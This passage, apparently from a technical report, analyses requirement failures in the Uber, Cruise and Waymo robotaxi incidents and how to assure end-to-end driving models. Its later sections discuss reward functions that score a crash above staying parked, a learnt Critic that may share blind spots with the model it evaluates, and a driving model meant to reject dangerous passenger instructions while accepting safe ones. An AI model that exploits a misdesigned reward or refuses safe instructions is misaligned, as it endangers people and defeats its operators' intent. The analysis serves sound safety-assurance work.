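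The other gap was that the Cruise car's software did not consider collisions between other road users. Almost five seconds before the car hit the woman, the software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but because of this gap the prediction had no effect. The car could also have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact.

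### Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped while children get on or off. Waymo's robotaxis often stopped but did not always stay stopped. The incident that prompted NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A robotaxi stopped beside a bus, then drove round the front of it, passing close to children who were getting off and then passing the extended stop arm on the other side.

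Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has features that keep a car from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While waiting for a stopped school bus, the software could treat the car as blocking the bus and move off to get out of its way. Waymo stated that the features had existed for some time, but the problem appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions.

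Each rule is sensible by itself, and a driver who knows both also knows not to move while a bus has its stop arm out. The missing requirement was that staying still for children takes priority over clearing the way. Waymo described its correction in almost exactly those terms.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of a car illegally passing a school bus. In October, engineers investigating a rise in these cases found the cause, and Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault, and said the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Its chief safety officer, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), claimed that the cars had 12 times fewer injury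 crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. He added that high standards also meant recognising when the cars should behave better.

Violations continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

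A careful and competent driver would have waited, but five other vehicles also passed the bus, so ordinary drivers would be a poor guide to the right requirement here.

If the remote answer removed the reason for waiting, correcting the order of the two rules could not have prevented this incident. Almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria its remote staff used to decide whether a car could pass a stopped bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The same letter defines the behaviour under investigation more broadly than the recall does, including passing a bus that is preparing to load, such as one whose stop arm has just begun to move. The recall correction applies once the red lights are flashing or the arm is out. A team that took its definition from the recall alone could leave out the moments just before, when children may already be walking towards the bus.

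In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the regulator found that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

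### Waymo's flood and roadworks recalls, 2026

Two further Waymo recalls concern hazards that any driver would stop for. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company reported that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. The perception system could detect the flooding, but the required response was wrong. The other recall covers cars that might enter a closed motorway construction zone and keep driving at speed. The planned correction includes detecting that the car is in such a zone, so perception may have been part of the fault.

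Waymo had no permanent remedy for flooding or roadworks when NHTSA acknowledged each recall. It instead narrowed the operational design domain, tightening weather limits and updating maps for floods, and restricting motorway driving for roadworks.

### Where each failure began

The table assigns the failures to the five steps. The assignments are judgements from the evidence, and the investigators did not use these categories.

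| Failure | Most likely step | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Decision never listed | Strong. The NTSB found that the design did not consider such pedestrians |
| Uber: a woman pushing a bicycle never classified as a pedestrian | Wrong definition, or a sound requirement not met | Undecided. It depends on how Uber told its labellers to treat people pushing bicycles |
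| Uber: one second without braking | Wrong number | Moderate. The NTSB accepted that a short delay could be reasonable in a test system with enough other protection |
| Cruise: moving off with a person underneath | Decision never listed | Moderate. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, which suggests that the car behaved as designed |
| Cruise: a frontal impact recorded as a side impact | Unstated condition, that tracking works up to the moment of contact | Weak. Exponent's published report has redactions |
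| Waymo: clearing the way for a bus that was loading | Unstated condition | Strong, but it rests on Waymo's own analysis |
| Waymo: the wrong remote answer in Austin | Cannot yet be placed | The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary findings |
| Waymo: slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane | Unstated condition | Moderate. The defect affects only faster roads, so the rule for slower ones may have been adequate |

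The classification is useful only for requirements specific enough to test. All the developers wanted their cars to avoid hitting people and to obey traffic law, so if requirements that general counted, every row could go under "a sound requirement not met", and the category would cover any accident without explaining it. A tester given the requirement "keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes" would know to switch an object's class from vehicle to bicycle and watch the predicted path, but a tester given only "avoid collisions" would not.

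The Uber delay depended on a condition, because one second was enough only if the operator was already watching. Uber had stated that condition in its operating rules, which told operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but it had not made sure that the condition held.

Few of these failures concern how often a detector finds people. Uber's software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, and Waymo's car in Atlanta stopped for the bus before driving round it. Higher recall would have changed neither outcome, because the errors lay in what the software predicted or did next. Three companies are too few to show that this pattern is general.

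In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The collision cannot yet go in the table because it is unclear whether a requirement was missing. If the Waymo vehicle was going too fast for a street where parked vehicles hid the kerb, its planner lacked a speed requirement or had one with the wrong number. If a careful driver would also have hit the child, there may have been no missing requirement.

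### Could anyone have known beforehand?

The requirement that would have prevented an accident is easy to name afterwards, but beforehand it was one of thousands that a team might have written. Nobody publishes a list of the hazards that engineers considered and rightly set aside. People also tend to exaggerate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. A fair answer to this objection should therefore use only what somebody knew, or could have read, before the accident.

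Uber's prediction software did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to expect them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians, and the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. A task analysis that included a few of those operators would probably have revealed the missing requirement.

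Uber also had evidence that operators did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its rule on phones. It nevertheless cut the number of people in each car from two to one in autumn 2017.

The loss of tracking history would have been harder to find, because drivers don't forget where somebody was a moment ago and so wouldn't think to mention it. Engineers could have found it by injecting errors in simulation, such as by changing a simulated pedestrian's class every half second and checking whether the car still predicted her path.

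The argument that a requirement was obvious only in hindsight is stronger for part of the Cruise case. Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and few analysts would have written down that exact sequence of events beforehand. Exponent concluded only that some drivers would have braked or swerved when the Nissan hit the woman. Requiring a vehicle to react to every possible collision between other road users could also cause a lot of needless braking.

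The requirement to stay still after a collision does not depend on that sequence of events, because a person can end up under a car in many ways, including a simple collision at a crossing. Applying the STPA question about commands given too early to "pull over after a collision" leads directly to the case of a person trapped underneath. Koopman makes the broader point that a robotaxi will regularly meet dangerous events it did not cause, and has to respond reasonably to most of them.

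In Waymo's case, the law on school buses was already published, and in 2024 Koopman and Widen had used children getting on and off school buses as their example of a harm that good overall figures could hide. Reviewers could have listed every rule that applies to a school bus and asked which should take priority when two of them conflict. Past driving gave no warning of the problem, because although Waymo's cars had covered more than 100 million miles by July 2025, the company says the conflict had no effect until the August release.

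More test driving would have been a slow way to find the conflict. NHTSA reported two million miles of driving a week, so the 12 citations amount to about one per 1.2 million miles. The true rate was higher, because police do not see every violation. A simulation could have produced the conflict in an afternoon by placing the car near a loading bus and varying what the software predicted the bus would do. Waymo would have needed to repeat that test for the August release, even though the rules about buses had not changed.

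The incidents after November 2025 differ from the earlier ones because Waymo and NHTSA already knew about the hazard. Axios had reported a call for Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Those hours and places are predictable, so Waymo could have excluded them from the operational design domain while it checked the correction, much as it later restricted motorway driving after the roadworks recall.

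## When one model makes the whole decision

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's software had stored a class and a predicted path for the woman at each moment. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may leave no such record, because it may never produce a class such as "pedestrian" or "bicycle".

Several developers are building networks of this kind. In its *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*, the chip company NVIDIA defines end-to-end driving as using one model to turn sensor data into the vehicle's trajectory. The model replaces separate components for detection, prediction and planning. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies taking this approach.

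The change removes a step between the hazard and the test evidence. In the pedestrian crossing example, the ML safety requirement applied to the model's detections, but a network that outputs only a path produces no detections to score. NVIDIA's own example of acceptable performance is still that the car should rarely fail to detect a pedestrian in its path, which assumes that the car reports detections.

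AMLAS was not designed for such networks. Paterson and colleagues mainly address conventional models rather than generative ones, and their stop-sign detector feeds a separate decision component.

The ground truth also changes, because developers often train an end-to-end network to copy recorded human driving, so the label for each image is what the driver did next. These recordings capture many unwritten decisions, such as slowing for a hidden kerb, but also bad ones, such as passing a stopped school bus. Distance from the recorded path is also a poor measure of safety, because stopping a metre earlier than the human driver did is usually safe, but stopping a metre later may mean hitting somebody.

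### Why a reward function is a requirement

Developers can also train a driving model by reinforcement learning. The model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a formula called the reward function awards or deducts points for the results. Training adjusts the model to collect more points. The person who writes the formula has to translate "get there safely" into numbers, which means deciding how many minutes of progress are worth one collision. Like other translated requirements, the formula can lose the original meaning.

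In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published reward functions, including one for a car crossing a simulated roundabout. Every tenth of a second, the car earned points equal to its speed in metres per second, up to a best speed of 5, and lost 0.1 points for the time taken. It lost 10 points for a collision and 1 for leaving its lane. The table uses the researchers' assumptions of a 125-metre route, a steady 5 metres per second and a 50-second time limit.

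| What the car does | Points for speed | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the route | 1,250 | −25 | 1,225 |
| Drives halfway, then crashes | 625 | −23.5 | 601.5 |
| Stays parked | 0 | −50 | −50 |

This formula scores a certain crash more than 650 points higher than leaving the car parked, though almost anyone would rather leave it parked. The penalty for a collision only cancels the points the car gains in about a fifth of a second.

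The completed trip still scores highest, so a model that could always drive safely would have a reason to do so. The wrong ranking matters when the model cannot be sure of arriving, for example in thick fog, when a careful driver would not set out. The formula also gives no bonus for arriving. A car that crashed in the last metre would score about 1,204, nearly as much as one that finished. (This figure and the next two are not from the paper.)

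The collision penalty would have to exceed 661.5 points for staying parked to score better than driving and being certain to crash halfway. A realistic safety requirement would need a far larger penalty. The researchers' estimates imply that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes roughly once every 2,000 kilometres. The penalty would have to be about 20 million points for a parked car to score better than one that crashed that often.

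Knox and colleagues could make the same comparison for nine reward functions, one of them for a racing game. Seven gave the crash the higher score. A collision about every kilometre would be acceptable under one of the other two, and about every 110 metres under the other. The functions came from research projects, so the results do not describe the formulas in production cars, which companies rarely publish.

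How researchers chose the numbers helps explain the results. All eight teams that described their process adjusted the formula by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. None had to derive the collision penalty from an acceptable crash rate. Most of the 19 papers in the wider review also rewarded driving habits instead of outcomes. One formula penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically.

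A developer might object that a very large penalty stops the model from learning, because standing still is the safest option. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* describes another option, counting safety violations separately and training the model to keep the count below a limit. This is closer to how people word safety requirements than a single total, which lets the model make up for a collision by driving faster.

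An assessor can check a reward function without access to the trained model. The simplest check is to write down pairs of trips that everybody would rank the same way and see whether the better trip in each pair scores higher. The assessor can then work out the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same, and look for outcomes that the formula leaves out.

The signs in the reward formula also need checking. As printed in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, the formula subtracts −10 for a collision, which would give the vehicle 10 points for hitting an obstacle. The trained vehicle hit the obstacle in fewer than 8 per cent of tests, so the software probably used the correct sign, but an assessor would need to see the code to be sure.

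### Keeping outputs that testers can score

One way to restore the missing link is to have the network output what it has detected as well as where it will drive. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts can all be trained together and pass each other embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning to a person. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which Waymo uses to check the car's plans, run simulations and evaluate its driving. A tester can compare the list of objects with the real scene and apply the same limits on recall and position as for a separate detector.

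Waymo considers these outputs essential. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that networks that go straight from pixels to steering risk "black box failures", because people cannot easily see how the networks reach a decision. Thirumalai, speaking for Waymo, told Axios the company had found that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo's post gives no figures for that comparison.

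The companies may differ less than this suggests. Waabi, which Axios groups with the end-to-end companies, claims that its end-to-end trained system is "fully interpretable".

Readable outputs help to show that the car is safe, but only if its driving depends on them. In Waymo's design, the part that plans the path also receives information through embeddings, so the car could list a pedestrian and still plan a path through her, or leave her off the list and stop anyway. So showing that the car finds 99 per cent of pedestrians would not show that it gives way to 99 per cent of them.

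An assessor could test the connection in two ways:

- Compare the list with the planned path in recorded driving, and count how often the path crosses a listed pedestrian's position.
- Delete a pedestrian from the model's internal results in simulation, and see whether the car still stops.

If the car behaves the same after the deletion, the list is not what makes it stop, so a requirement on the list provides little assurance about the driving.

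Many of the driver's decisions are also not written down. The list can record that a woman is standing at the kerb, but not how early the car should slow down for her or when it may pass. Waymo presents this partly as an advantage, since in larger models the data determine what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors". The school-bus recall concerned one of these unwritten decisions.

### Setting requirements for the whole vehicle

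Another approach sets requirements only on what the vehicle does, accepting that the inside of the network may be unreadable. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says developers cannot just add data and hope that "hallucinations go away". He wants a system that learns end to end but is "functionally safe" and has a "robust behavioral safety case", meaning an argument for its safety based on how the vehicle behaves.

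When one model makes the whole decision, nobody has to restate a requirement such as "the vehicle stops before an occupied crossing" in terms of pixels, because it already applies to the whole vehicle. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* likewise argues that the more control a learnt policy has, the more its requirements overlap with those of the system. This is because a single action, such as turning the wheels slightly left, is hard to call safe or unsafe without knowing what comes before and after it.

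In the paper's example, a model fully controls a small simulated delivery vehicle, and the engineers pass the system requirements unchanged to the model's developers. An independent team then tests the vehicle from random starting points and from points close to an obstacle.

| Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal before the energy runs out in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6%, fails |
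| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average, fails |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The targeted test exposed a weakness that the random test had missed, and the researchers concluded that the team should return to an earlier stage.

The example also shows that a requirement can lose meaning even when it isn't translated. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the team tested the average. If a quarter of the missions spent 50 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent 4, the average would be 15.5 and the vehicle would still pass. The success rate of 60.8 per cent is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be 60 or lower. The formulas for a further, mathematical check swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require a collision in at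 least 60 per cent of missions.

#### Scenarios and crash rates

For road vehicles, developers combine scenario tests with crash statistics. Waymo's safety report (2020) lists tests of basic driving skills and common crash situations. A structured safety case can include such evidence without any detector scores. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Warwick, applies such a case to a car with an end-to-end driving model and covers requirements, testing and the period after deployment.

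The strongest evidence for this approach comes from Waymo's fleet, although Waymo's network is not purely end to end. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. The cars had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in the same cities in each of three categories: crashes that caused any injury, caused serious injury or worse, or set off an airbag. These are the company's own figures, and they compare the cars with average drivers, not careful and competent ones.

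Even this mileage is too small to establish whether the fleet's death rate is below the American average. If the fleet had caused no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about one death per 57 million miles, which is still higher than that average.

When engineers change one component of a conventional system, they can often reuse test results for the others, but after retraining a single network that makes the whole decision, they have to repeat every test scenario.

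Someone also has to decide which harms count. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that after several incidents in which pets died, Waymo tried to build trust by describing how its system works as well as publishing crash statistics. A comparison of human injuries leaves out pet deaths, near misses that frighten pedestrians, and cars that block ambulances, unless the team adds a measure for each.

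An assessor should ask who wrote the scenarios and who judges the results. Waymo uses a learnt model called the Critic to find bad driving, and says that without a good one, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo also says that the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same underlying model, so they may miss the same problems. The simulator and Critic are also used to train the driving model through reinforcement learning, which uses rewards and penalties, so the Critic's standard of good driving can affect both training and evaluation. To test the Critic, an assessor could show it recordings that independent driving examiners have already marked, including some with serious faults, and count the faults it misses.

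### Writing rules for the model

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of research, finds that most public evidence for end-to-end systems still consists of benchmark scores. It predicts that practical vehicles will need additional mechanisms to monitor or constrain the network while it drives. Developers can write these constraints into separate software or give them to the model in words.

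#### Rules in separate software

NVIDIA argues that regulators require more than human-level driving performance. Its Halos system surrounds driving models with rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, that engineers designed to stay within defined bounds. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes the arrangement as an end-to-end system running alongside a conventional safety system. Waymo has a similar layer, which checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and is meant to stop the car from following a dangerous one.

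This brings back the bounded component. A rule such as "brake if the path crosses a pedestrian" depends on the pedestrian's location, so the safety system needs a detector, and the detector needs requirements like those for the crossing. Engineers can then use the methods designed for conventional models, but only for decisions they have managed to write as rules. The driving model still decides everything else, such as how much room to leave a cyclist when the law gives no distance.

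The benefit depends on whether the two systems fail separately. Suppose a driving model proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 kilometres and the safety system blocks 99 per cent of them. A dangerous path then gets through once every million kilometres. If half of the dangerous paths arise because both systems miss the same pedestrian, one gets through about every 20,000 kilometres. (The figures are invented.)

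Waymo calls its checking layer independent, but its 2025 description says that the main model produces signals for validating paths and that the layer itself relies on AI. An assessor should therefore find out which sensors and learnt parts the main model and the checking layer share. The most direct test is to send the checking layer a large set of dangerous and safe paths and count how many of each it blocks.

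#### Rules in words

Some driving models accept language directly. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke presents EMMA, a Waymo research model that takes camera images and written commands such as "turn left" and outputs the points the car should drive through. In principle, a developer could add an instruction such as "never pass a school bus while its stop arm is out".

A model trained on large amounts of text may also supply decisions that nobody has written down. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A conventional planner might drive past, but a vision-language model, which interprets images using knowledge from text, can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo uses such models only for advice, because it finds them too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space.

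To check such advice, an assessor still needs a set of unusual scenes with agreed responses. The assessor also has to test the model that runs in the car. Waymo and NVIDIA both use large "teacher" models to train smaller ones for vehicles, and the smaller model may not repeat a good answer from its teacher. NVIDIA's teacher models also write out their reasoning step by step. The assessor can read this reasoning, but has to check that the planned path matches it.

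Instructions from passengers create a further hazard. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues study SimLingo, a driving model that follows written instructions in a simulator. Their two safety goals are that the model rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. Carmakers' usual hazard analysis lists only dangerous events, so the researchers extend it to include safe instructions and their expected results. They then build the safety argument around nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection.

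The work provides a structure for a safety case but little evidence that SimLingo is safe. The published case is partial, and the paper gives no figures for how often the model rejects dangerous instructions. It also leaves people with the hardest decision, which is whether an instruction is safe, because Yu and colleagues find that this depends heavily on context. "Reverse two metres" is harmless in an empty car park but dangerous when a child is behind the car.

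An assessor could test each instruction in matched pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard, such as the same car park with and without the child. The requirement would need one limit on how often the model follows dangerous instructions and another on how often it refuses safe ones. Without the second limit, a model could pass by refusing every instruction, including a passenger's request to stop because somebody was caught in the door.
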